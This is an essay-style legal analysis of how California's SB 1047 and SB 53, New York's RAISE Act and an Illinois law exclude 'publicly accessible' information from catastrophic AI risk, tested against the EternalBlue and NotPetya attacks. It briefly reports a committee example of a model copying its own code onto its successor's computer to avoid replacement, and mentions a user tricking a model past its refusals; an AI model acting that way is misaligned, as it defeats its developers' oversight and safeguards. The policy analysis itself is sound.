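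The proposed amendment would have exempted public information and anything a human expert could supply. The commenter argued that models should be allowed to write computer viruses because human experts already can. The law would still have covered designing a frightening new biological virus, which the commenter said no expert could yet do. In case this was too permissive, the commenter suggested limiting the exemption to cyber risks.

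The commenter argued that software can be repaired, so a company whose systems a language model can break into should fix them, perhaps with the help of a language model, and should not expect to sue the model's developer afterwards. The commenter expected some chaos at first but thought the benefits of capable models would outweigh it.

Somebody replied that humans charge far more for writing viruses than a model costs to run. The commenter answered that humans also charge far more for useful work, so cheapness was no reason to single out the harm. That is true as far as it goes, but the high price reflects a scarcity that limits how many attacks happen. Few experts can turn the Larkspur write-up into an attack, most of them have honest jobs, and the rest want to be paid. An exemption for whatever an expert could supply would therefore cover help that the clerk can't readily get.

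The proposal would have excused the developer in the clerk's case. It would also have excused nearly everything else under the instructions half of the cyber clause, because human experts wrote almost all the exploits that existed in 2024. Only an attack beyond any human's ability would have counted, and a developer could always have said that some expert would eventually have managed it. leogao took nearly the opposite view, that a model's help probably did count if the only experts who could have given it were unwilling.

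The case for treating cyber risk separately is stronger than the case for the exemption itself. Vendors can send a patch to thousands of customers in a day, and there is no equivalent for the human body. But the hospitals in the example already had a patch and had not installed it.

### The letters to Sacramento

Companies and politicians wrote long letters about SB 1047 that summer but hardly mentioned the exclusion. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23, offering to support the bill if the legislature made a list of changes. Two of these concerned the definition of critical harm. Anthropic wanted to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, and to remove a "vague catch-all" for other harms of similar severity. The final text kept the catch-all. Anthropic did not ask to change the treatment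 of public information.

In one passage of the letter, Anthropic accepted that a laptop maker should not answer for a terrorist who uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way of preventing it. The company argued that AI systems were different because developers can train them not to take part in destructive acts. By that reasoning, the important difference between the video and the model in the teacher comparison is that only the model can be trained to refuse to teach the clerk. This supports a duty to train models well, but it doesn't settle whether a model should refuse to explain a write-up that security researchers published openly.

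The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 and devoted a section of its letter to the bill's vagueness. It complained that the bill left "outputs", "influence" and "environments" undefined and gave little guidance on "reasonable assurance". It did not object to "publicly accessible", which was at least as vague. The firm also argued that the bill would add little because federal law already made large cyberattacks a crime.

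The timing explains some of this silence, because both letters predate the August amendments that added the reference to an ordinary person. The earlier exclusion was more generous to developers than the final one, and the two companies had little reason to draw attention to it.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected both before and after those amendments. Wiener answered a letter from her on August 11, and none of the objections he took up concerned public information. Her remaining complaints, as quoted in From the New World, were that the bill had little evidence behind it, used arbitrary thresholds, dealt with risks that the federal government should handle, and would hurt open-source developers by making them liable for what others did with their models. This last complaint is the closest to the clause's subject, because a developer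 that has published its model's weights can't stop the clerk from using the model as a tutor. But Lofgren was objecting to liability for other people's conduct, whether or not the information behind it was public.

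## The exclusion as enacted in California and New York

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, went through much of 2025 without a public-information exclusion. In July the bill defined catastrophic risk through a list of "dangerous capabilities". The Assembly privacy committee's analysis that month, *SB 53* (2025), summarised the list, which included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and mentioned no exception for information available elsewhere.

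By September 5, the drafters had merged the dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, removed the words about assisting in a cyberattack, and added the exclusion. For cyber harm, removing those words matters more than adding the exclusion.

### Why the drafters added it

In its analysis for a September 11 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025) listed the exclusion among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes much larger concessions, which removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

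The committee didn't name anyone who had asked for the exclusion, and no opponent asked for it in the letters quoted in the legislature's analyses. The closest objection came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 version, quotes its complaint that companies could face investigation over what a model "might enable". But the association wanted clear technical criteria, which the exclusion doesn't provide. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the September 5 text's treatment of company size, models modified by others, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. Opponents may have asked for the exclusion in private, or the drafters may have kept it from SB 1047 because they expected opponents to like it.

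The committee held its hearing six days after the date of the amendments, which left little time to argue about the new wording. It warned that some advocates might not have updated their positions.

The committee did give a reason for the harm definition as a whole. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The committee quoted the group's advice that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. It wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk "to that end".

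It then said that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making a new one. It also said that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malicious code and also find exploitable flaws on its own.

The working group's advice explains part of the exclusion well. If the point is to compare models with earlier technologies, it makes sense to discount what a library or search engine would have supplied, and to leave other AI models out of the comparison. But the committee's pathogen example is about the danger of combining public information, which the exclusion could excuse if courts read it broadly. The cyber example matches the bill even less well, because writing malicious code for a person to use is assistance, and the September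 text no longer counted assistance with a cyberattack.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, states the exclusion in four phrases. Each phrase differs from SB 1047 or leaves open a question that SB 1047 also left open.

**"Information that a frontier model outputs"** is close to the 2024 wording, and the act doesn't define "information". Like SB 1047, it uses "outputs" more broadly elsewhere, so a robot arm's movement can be an output without being information in any ordinary sense. The exclusion covers a risk "from" public information, so if a model supplies a public recipe and then corrects the user's mistakes for a week, some of the risk comes from the corrections. The act gives no rule for dividing a risk between public and non-public help.

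SB 53's phrase "otherwise publicly accessible" returns to the wording that the Assembly's privacy committee wrote in June 2024. The final SB 1047 had required information to be "reasonably" accessible "by an ordinary person", and SB 53 contains neither qualification. The warehouse clerk can download the Larkspur write-up, as can everyone else, so under SB 53 his difficulty in following it no longer affects whether it is accessible.

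A court might infer that the legislature meant to reject the ordinary-person test, since the same senator wrote both bills. The inference would be fairly weak, because SB 1047 never became law and the committee didn't explain the difference. Still, a court would find it hard to read that test into a statute whose drafters had the wording available and didn't use it.

The phrase also doesn't specify when the information must be public. A developer might assess a model in March, release it in April, and learn of an attack in November. If a researcher published the relevant material in June, the information was secret when the developer assessed the model and public when the attack occurred. The sensible course is to judge each duty when it falls due, so that the same capability could belong in the April transparency report and yet lead to no reportable incident in November. The act doesn't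 settle the question of timing, or whether "publicly accessible" includes an exploit that a broker will sell to anyone who can pay, or one on a criminal forum that admits anybody who asks.

The phrase "in a substantially similar form" is new, and it may partly replace the earlier reference to an ordinary person. The exclusion probably doesn't protect the developer in Calvin's virology example, because a single set of instructions is not in substantially the same form as dozens of papers that each contain a fragment of them.

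The August 2024 wording depended on the reader, whereas SB 53 requires a comparison of two texts. That test is easier for developers to apply, because they don't have to imagine who is asking. But it gives less certain protection against help that consists of explanation. If the clerk's model rewrites the Larkspur write-up in plain English, a court could hold that the form has changed, because jargon has become directions that a beginner can follow. It could equally hold that a paraphrase is substantially similar to its original. A published exploit translated into another programming language seems more clearly similar to the original, even if the translation is the only version that runs on the user's computer.

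Borrowing copyright law's own test of "substantial similarity" would be a mistake. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea and leaves others free to use the idea itself, which in exploit knowledge is usually the dangerous part.

The phrase **"from a source other than a foundation model"** stops the baseline from rising with each model release. The act defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks, with no minimum size. A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion on the grounds that a cheap model, or an open-weight model anyone can download, would have given the same answer.

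The exclusion does not cover information available only from other models, so the definition overstates marginal risk. If millions of people already have a small model that gives certain dangerous instructions, a new model that gives the same instructions adds very little risk. The developer can still make that argument under a separate part of the definition, which covers only risks to which the developer's activity would "materially contribute". But the drafters had a good reason to keep the argument out of the exclusion, because otherwise developers could have used each model's answers to excuse the same answers from the next model.

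SB 53 still doesn't define "source", so it remains unclear how the exclusion treats model output that a user has posted on a website. The word could mean the place where people find the information or the system that first produced it. The second meaning fits the drafters' apparent purpose better, but it is hard to apply because researchers use models to write code and readers often can't tell which parts a model wrote. Search engines create a similar problem when they show an AI-written summary above links on the same page.

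A smaller difficulty is that a narrow AI system, such as one trained only to produce exploits, might not be a foundation model, because its training data isn't broad and it does one kind of task. If its owner offered it to the public, its output could count as coming from a public source.

Summaries of the law often leave out these limits, which makes the exclusion seem broader than it is. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum guide, correctly notes that the last amendments added the exclusion, but it describes information that people can get "without a frontier model". Under that paraphrase, a smaller model would wrongly count as a public source. The committee's list of changes left out the words about foundation models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, refers only to "otherwise publicly available information", which leaves out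 both those words and the requirement that the information be available in a similar form.

### What the cyber clause already leaves out

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "expert-level assistance" only with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers a cyberattack only when a frontier model engages in it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 1047 covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

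This suggests that the exclusion removes little from the cyber clause. The clerk who learns from a chatbot how to attack hospitals runs the attack himself. The cyber clause doesn't cover such an attack, even if it kills 60 people and all the information he got from the chatbot was secret, so the developer wouldn't need the exclusion.

The drafting history supports this reading. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack and did not require the model to act alone. A court that read the enacted text to cover assistance would restore words the legislature removed.

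The legislature's findings support the opposite reading, because they express concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions, including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". A malicious use implies a malicious user, and most hacking with AI has one. But findings generally help a court choose between plausible meanings of an unclear provision, and they don't add a category that the provision lacks. Malicious use can also overlap with unsupervised conduct by the model, as when a criminal tells a model to steal from a bank's computers and then leaves it unsupervised.

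That case is unclear under the cyber clause because the act doesn't say how much supervision is meaningful, or whose supervision counts. A criminal who approves every command clearly supervises the attack. It is less clear whether a criminal does so by checking in twice during the night, or by picking three hospitals from a list the model has prepared. If the attacker's own supervision counts, close supervision takes an attack outside the definition, even though the hospitals suffer the same damage as they would from an unsupervised one.

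This oddity matters less for risk assessments than for incident reports. A developer assessing a new model has to consider what it could do, and a model that can carry out a large attack alone poses the risk even if most criminals would prefer to watch it work. After an attack, the developer has to establish what the attacker did.

Hacking advice might count by two other routes, but neither is promising. The definition also covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which requires the model to do the evading. If the clerk tricks a model into ignoring its instructions to refuse, a lawyer could say that the model has escaped its developer's control, but in the ordinary meaning the clerk has evaded the developer's safeguards. The committee's examples in its discussion of loss of control fit the ordinary meaning. In one, a model that researchers were about to replace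 copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor.

The weapons provision might also cover help with a cyberattack. If a model helps someone take over a chemical plant's controls and release a poisonous gas, a prosecutor might call that expert-level assistance in releasing a chemical weapon. A storage tank isn't normally a weapon, but an attacker could arguably make it one. If that argument succeeded, the exclusion would matter again, because advice about the plant's software might be public.

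Apart from such unusual cases, the claim holds. SB 53's cyber clause had already dropped advice to human attackers, so the exclusion had no such advice to apply to. The September drafters also narrowed cyber harm by requiring the damage to come from a single incident, where the July text had allowed "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A model that attacks forty hospitals in one night has probably caused one incident, but that is harder to say of a model that attacks one hospital a week for most of a year.

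### Whether commands count as information

A determined lawyer could still argue under SB 53, as under SB 1047, that the commands a model sends *during* an attack are public information. This broad reading could leave the cyber clause with nothing to cover.

The act's layout gives the argument some support, because the exclusion applies to the whole definition of catastrophic risk and not just to advice about weapons. A developer could add that applying it to the whole definition would be pointless if it never covered autonomous cyberattacks.

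A general exclusion doesn't have to remove something from every part of a definition. The public-information exclusion can cover many cases under the weapons provision, where the harm usually comes from what a model tells a person. It might also apply when a model escapes its developer's control and posts a weapon recipe that was already published.

The structure of the definition is a stronger reason to reject the argument. It refers to "providing" assistance for weapons but to "engaging in conduct" for cyberattacks and crimes. In a cyberattack on a hospital, the harm comes from what the model does to the hospital's computers, and it occurs even if nobody learns anything from the model's output.

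Extortion shows how badly the wide reading would work. The same provision covers a model that, acting alone, commits what would be extortion if a person did it. A model can do this almost entirely with words, by writing to a company, threatening to publish stolen files, and demanding money. Ransom notes are common online, many of them in nearly identical language. If the model's note therefore counted as public information, the exclusion would remove a crime that the definition expressly includes. It would also remove theft by false pretence, which often takes no more than a convincing email.

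Even on the wide reading, the developer would have to show that the information was available in a substantially similar form. As under SB 1047, the developer would have its strongest case if the model ran a published exploit unaltered, because most other commands in an intrusion contain details specific to the victim, such as a stolen password. But the decision to run the exploit, and the persistence to run it against thousands of machines, would still come from the model.

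The narrow reading is therefore much better. Under it, a model acting alone falls within the cyber clause whether the flaw it uses is secret or widely known. But someone other than a court may choose between the readings first.

### Developers apply the clause first

A large developer tests its own models under a framework it wrote, so it is the first to decide whether a risk falls within the definition. If it concludes that a model's hacking ability involves only public information, it may leave that ability out of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and would then have no assessment of it to summarise.

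Outsiders might never learn that the developer had relied on the exclusion. The act lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and certain other interests, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those interests permit. The act has no similar requirement for risks that a developer leaves out because it considers them outside the definition.

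A developer that took the wide reading and announced that its model posed no catastrophic cyber risk could also have a defence if the attorney general disagreed. The ban on false or misleading statements doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. That defence covers only statements, so a developer couldn't rely on it if it failed to report an incident or broke its own framework.

A developer must also decide whether the exclusion applies before it knows whether it must report an incident. Members of the public can report incidents too, so victims of an attack can report it even if the developer interprets its own duty narrowly and does not. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries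 without naming companies.

The exclusion also affects employees. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An engineer who thinks her employer's model is dangerous because it makes old exploits easy to use may be unsure whether the exclusion rules out that danger. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger qualifies, so she can still be protected if she makes an honest mistake about the unclear clause. The act also protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, and California's general labour law protects employees who report other violations of law. But a lawyer may give a cautious answer to an employee who asks before reporting.

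No regular review will correct a misreading of the exclusion. Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the exclusion. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general issue regulations, but only on which developers the law covered.

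A court would most likely address the question if the attorney general sued a developer for failing to publish or report something and the developer used the exclusion as a defense. Neither Wiley's alert nor a guide from another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cites a ruling or official guidance on the clause. New York courts cannot have applied that state's version yet, because it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

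### New York's first version used causation

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without a public-information exclusion. That version, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), instead used rules on causation to address human wrongdoers.

The bill counted a harm as critical if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage, and if a large developer had caused it, or materially enabled it, by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model's own conduct. As in the final SB 1047, the definition determined whether a company could release a model, because the bill prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

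When a person inflicted the harm, three further conditions applied. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in bringing the harm about. The person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. The conduct also had to be something that a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated.

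Public availability would have mattered under these conditions, but only as evidence. Suppose a skilled criminal asks a model for an exploit that he could have copied from a free attack tool. The developer could argue that the model was hardly a substantial factor, because a refusal would have delayed the criminal by only a minute. But the clerk got nowhere with the public write-up until the model explained it, so in his case the developer couldn't end the inquiry by showing that the write-up was on the internet.

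The state would have found the foreseeability condition harder to meet. A company that gives a capable coding model to millions of people can foresee that somebody will misuse it, but it is much less clear that a catastrophic attack is a *probable* consequence of the release. The answer might depend on whether a court considered all the model's users together or only the one who did the damage.

Under this approach, a court deciding whether a refusal would have prevented the harm would naturally ask where else the attacker could have gone, including to other AI models. As more models became able to teach the clerk, each developer could more easily argue that its own refusal would have changed nothing. SB 53 avoids this problem by not counting other foundation models as public sources, so new releases don't strengthen the defence.

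A clear advantage of the causation conditions was that they applied only to harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor", so they couldn't excuse a model that carried out an attack by itself. They lacked a phrase like "information that a frontier model outputs" that a developer could have used to argue that its model's commands were already public.

The June bill didn't mention cyberattacks. To be covered, a cyberattack had to be conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person committed it. The bill also included "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime", which could have covered some hacking advice, because someone who aids a crime usually helps another person commit it.

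It is uncertain whether they would have covered the clerk's chatbot. His questions steered the model, so the developer could argue that they were meaningful human intervention. The state could reply that no person intervened in how the model answered, and that counting the criminal's own requests as intervention would make the words about aiding and abetting largely redundant.

The state would then have to imagine a human in the model's place. A commenter on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a section-by-section reading of the bill, thought this wording dealt with the objection that an AI can't intend a crime because it has no mental state. Imagining a human works fairly well for a model that empties bank accounts, but less well for aiding and abetting, which depends heavily on what the helper knew. A human tutor would look like a teacher when answering the clerk's early questions but might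 look like an accomplice when answering the last few.

Zvi supported the bill and thought a developer whose model met all these conditions would clearly have done something wrong. But he summarised the definition as covering conduct that was autonomous *or* criminal, when the bill required both. A hacker who directed a model throughout would have been covered much more easily under his summary than under the bill's wording.

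### New York copies California

New York governors often negotiate changes to a bill as a condition of signing it, and the legislature then passes the changes as a "chapter amendment". In October 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that Governor Kathy Hochul might use this process to bring RAISE closer to the California law. That would help address the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of rules. Hochul signed RAISE on December 19. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27.

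The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the June article. Its definition of catastrophic risk copies California's, including the exclusion, word for word. The amendment lowers the casualty threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50, and it removes the conditions on human causation, the words about aiding and abetting, and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

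The new findings don't explain the exclusion. New York even shortened California's finding about catastrophic risks, leaving out the reference to AI-enabled hacking. New York seems to have adopted the exclusion with the rest of the definition because the two states wanted matching laws.

A large developer sued by the attorney general may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the alleged harm. In the June version, a definition also set conditions on human causation, but those conditions were dropped.

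The frontier bills from California, New York and Illinois in these two years compare as follows:

| Bill or law | Cyber harm counted | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | A model conducts or assists in a cyberattack | No exclusion |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | A model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Excluded if available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model |
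| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | A model commits, or aids and abets, certain crimes without meaningful human intervention | No exclusion, but causation conditions apply when a person inflicts the harm |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as enacted SB 53 | Same words as SB 53 |
| Illinois law, enacted July 2026 | Virtually the same as SB 53 | Same words as SB 53 |

The same words may come to mean different things in the two states, because New York gave an agency more power to interpret them. The amendment creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules to implement the law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this office as one of the main additions to what California requires.

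The office can't repeal the exclusion, but it could probably explain what "substantially similar form" means or state that the exclusion doesn't apply to a model's own conduct. It may also consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and could use that power to make developers list the risks they left out because the information was already public, and the sources they relied on. New York already requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the subjects in their frameworks, a phrase that isn't in California's act.

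New York's shorter reporting deadline makes such guidance more useful. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Three days after an attack, investigators may not yet know which flaw the attacker used or whether someone had already published a way to exploit it. A developer that took the wide reading would have to find out whether such a method was already public before deciding whether to report. Under the narrow reading, it would not need to find this out if its model had carried out the attack alone.

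From January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. Unlike the review by California's Department of Technology, this report can address the definition of catastrophic risk and the exclusion within it.

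## When the exploit is already published: EternalBlue

The objection to the exclusion is strongest where an attacker's most important tool can be downloaded for free, as in two attacks in 2017. In both, the attackers broke into Windows computers with EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built in secret and a group of hackers had put online.

### From the patch to NotPetya

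EternalBlue exploits a flaw in SMBv1, an old version of the system Windows computers use to share files and printers. An attacker can run programs on a vulnerable machine by sending it specially crafted messages. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, and described it in *MS17-010* (2017). Two days later, in CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), the US government urged administrators to install it.

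In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction what it said were NSA tools, but nobody paid the price it wanted, according to a security advisory from mnemonic (2017). On April 14, 2017, the group released EternalBlue and other tools to the public for free. The Washington Times (2017) reported that a blog post in the group's name directed visitors to download hundreds of megabytes of code. That night, Microsoft said it had already patched the flaws, according to an update to *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017).

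WannaCry, a worm that copied itself from one computer to the next, began spreading on May 12. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and its victims included many British hospitals. NotPetya followed on June 27. It also looked like ransomware, but CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case file from a NATO-affiliated research centre, treats the ransom as a cover, partly because the attackers had collected only about $10,000 after a week. The patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya did.

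Estimates of WannaCry's cost vary too much to show whether it would have passed the thresholds in these laws. NotPetya is a better test, because CCDCOE puts its worldwide losses above $10 billion. The drug company Merck reported losses of about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House blamed the Russian military and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. In October 2020 the Justice Department charged six Russians over the attack, according to Security Management's *U.S. Charges Russian Hackers in Most Destructive Cyberattack in History*.

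### If a model had supplied the code

Suppose that frontier models had existed in 2017, that NotPetya's developers had asked one for EternalBlue instead of downloading it, and that the model had returned the code exactly as the Shadow Brokers posted it.

Under the final SB 1047, the developer would very probably have been excused. An ordinary person could get the file by following a link on a blog. Running it took some skill, but the Shadow Brokers had released a finished tool, unlike the obscure virology papers in Calvin's example, which only a specialist could combine. The answer is even clearer under SB 53, because the two copies are identical and the public one came from a leak. The amount of damage makes no difference under either law, so the exclusion would still remove the model's contribution if NotPetya had cost $100 billion.

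Both definitions would have raised other difficulties. SB 1047's cyber clause covered critical infrastructure only if its loss would seriously affect California, and the security firm ESET, cited by Axios, estimated that 80 percent of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. SB 53 has no geographical limit, but it counts only damage to property or loss of it. The $10 billion estimate is of economic losses, including business that companies could not do while their computers were down. Wiped data might count, because AGORA's copy of the act defines property to include intangible property. SB 53's cyber clause would also have left out code that a model merely handed to human attackers.

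The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have given the same result under a different test, which was whether the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. It would not have been for the Russian military, which could get the exploit online. The different wordings therefore lead to the same result when a model repeats a finished exploit, although they lead to different results for explanations and half-finished exploits.

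### What the attackers could not download

EternalBlue was only one part of NotPetya. The attackers broke into a small Ukrainian software firm whose accounting program many local businesses used, and sent their malware to the firm's customers as an update. No public source contained a plan for doing this. The attackers also had to write the program that used EternalBlue to spread between machines and wrecked their disks, though they borrowed parts of it from older ransomware. They also chose the target country and the date, the eve of a Ukrainian public holiday.

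NotPetya could also spread without EternalBlue. It collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so it could reach patched machines. A developer whose model had supplied only EternalBlue could therefore have argued, without mentioning the exclusion, that much of the damage would have happened anyway.

If a model had helped to break into the software firm or write the worm, the exclusion would not have covered that help. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that the model gave precise instructions for the attack, and the developer could not have defended itself by pointing out that one component was on the internet. The final text, like SB 53, had no rule for harm enabled by both public and non-public help, but it would be strange to read it as letting one public file excuse everything else the model supplied.

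### Whether this is a hole

Critics of the exclusion can point out that legislators wrote these definitions to catch rare and enormous losses, yet the costliest cyberattack on record relied heavily on material that anybody could download. The attackers didn't need a new exploit, because so many organisations had left an old flaw unpatched. The exclusion discounts known exploits, which are a large part of how such attacks work.

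The reply is that a model makes no difference when it repeats an exploit anyone can download. If the model had refused, the NotPetya attackers would have downloaded the file themselves and attacked on the same day. Refusing would also have inconvenienced administrators who wanted to test their own networks with the same code. If repeating a published exploit met the harm definition, nearly every model trained on public code would meet it, and the definition would no longer distinguish the dangerous models from the rest.

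The reply is convincing for the Russian military, but less so for a beginner who, like the one with the free Larkspur tool, would not have known which of the published files to use. EternalBlue itself is still public, so any case against the developer would have to rest on the model's choice of file and the advice it gave with it.

### How often attackers use published exploits

EternalBlue is unusual because attackers use very few catalogued flaws, and most never get a working public exploit. The most recent large sample is in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), in which Mosk, an economist, followed about 103,000 flaws until October 2026. Two security companies also publish counts, VulnCheck in its *Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) and Flashpoint in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction,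 Vol. 7* (2021) is older but examines the effects of publication more closely. The table combines Mosk's figures, which he reports by vendor group.

| Source | Flaws counted | With public exploit code | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosk | About 103,000, published January 2024 to March 2026 | About 4.5% | About 1.6% |
| Condon and colleagues | About 40,000 with 2025 catalogue numbers, as of December 31, 2025 | 26%, including written exploit details | 1% |
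| Flashpoint | 21,667, disclosed in the first half of 2026 | 19% | No comparable share |
| Cyentia Institute | Published 2017 to 2020 | 6.5% | 3.7% |

The figures for exploit code differ so much mainly because the researchers count different things. Mosk counts working demonstrations, while Condon and colleagues also count written details of how to exploit a flaw. They found nearly three quarters of their 2025 exploits through advisories from organisations that assign catalogue numbers. The distinction matters under SB 53 because a developer whose model wrote a working program would struggle to show that a paragraph in an advisory was the same information "in a substantially similar form".

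Finished exploits are much rarer. Condon and colleagues classed more than 98 percent of the exploits they tracked in 2025 as proof-of-concept code. They counted 417 new exploits ready for repeated use, but 70 percent of these were private or available only in commercial products, leaving roughly 125 that the public could download, nearly all from Metasploit. VulnCheck sells exploits and made most of the commercial ones itself, so it knows that part of the market better than others do.

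About a third of the flaws that attackers do use have public exploit code. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated public exploit for 36.4 percent. The true share is probably higher, because their system records only some of the places where people publish code. The Cyentia figures give almost the same proportion, since 1.3 percent of all flaws had both public code and recorded exploitation. Some of the remaining flaws needed no special code to exploit. Criminals exploited others with methods they kept private. Condon and colleagues found no public or commercial exploit for a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups are known to have used.

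However, counting flaws understates the importance of published exploit code, because attacks concentrate on a few flaws. Among exploited flaws, Cyentia found nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity against those with published code as against those without it.

Exploitation often begins before there is any public information to repeat. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) looked at 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. For 23 percent, the evidence dated from on or before the day the flaw was catalogued. The median delay between cataloguing and first evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But 30 percent of the flaws were more than a year old when the first evidence appeared (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

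Google's security researchers, using a different measure, estimate that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days *before* the patch, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The results from the two measures are compatible, because zero-days lower an average much more than a median. The exclusion has little bearing on zero-days, but it could matter a good deal for the old flaws in the tail, which included EternalBlue by the time of NotPetya.

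### Whether publishing code leads to more attacks

If publishing an exploit makes attacks more common, it is harder to argue that one more copy from a model is harmless. The Cyentia study found that attacks started an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. The study used scans of 13 million computers and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, and records of attacks from the security company Fortinet and others.

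This doesn't prove that the code caused the attacks. Researchers and criminals are both drawn to easily exploited flaws in popular products, which would attract more attacks even if nobody published anything. According to TMCnet (2020), an earlier study in the series, covering 473 exploited flaws, suggested that published code may instead help defenders write detection rules and so notice attacks they would otherwise have missed. But in the later study, detection rules arrived later than usual when code was released before a patch, which counts against that explanation in those cases. Organisations also took about 10 days longer to fix the flaws.

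Mosk's newer evidence is about disclosing flaws, not exploit code. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The firms then disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, relative to Chinese firms without access. The number that attackers exploited did not change detectably, and the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. Mosk calls the fall suggestive, because only 13 firms had access. His result is reassuring about advisories, but it is weak evidence about releases of exploit code like the Shadow Brokers', because many of the newly disclosed flaws may never have had a public exploit.

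### Forums, paid feeds and deleted code

EternalBlue was clearly public after April 14, 2017. Other exploits are harder to classify, and SB 53 doesn't define "publicly accessible".

The Shadow Brokers' auction shows that a file can be publicly available while the information in it is not. For months anyone could download the group's encrypted files, but the contents were unreadable until the group published the password to one set on April 8, 2017.

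A criminal forum is harder to classify. If existing members have to vouch for newcomers, the forum is private in any ordinary sense, however many members it has. If anybody can register, a developer could argue that it is public. That argument would probably have failed under the final SB 1047, because an ordinary person doesn't know where such forums are and can't reasonably be expected to visit them. SB 53 has no "ordinary person" wording, but its exclusion appears to be meant for information that a library or search engine would provide, not for information from a forum for stolen passwords.

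It may also be hard to prove afterwards who could read a post on a forum or in a chat group, because such posts disappear. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data draw on both public and private Telegram channels, and a language model sorts the posts, but nobody has measured its accuracy. Such data may be good enough for research, but a developer would need better evidence that the public had access.

**Paid exploit feeds** are arguably public if anyone with a credit card can buy them, just as most people would call a newspaper public even if they have to subscribe. A feed whose seller chooses its customers is different, because not everyone can buy it. VulnCheck gave its customers a ready-to-use exploit within days of the disclosure of React2Shell, the widely exploited web flaw of December 2025. A working demonstration was also freely available by then. A developer whose model had produced the ready-to-use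 version would have a stronger case relying on the free demonstration than on the paid feed, but it would have to show that the demonstration was substantially similar to what its model produced.

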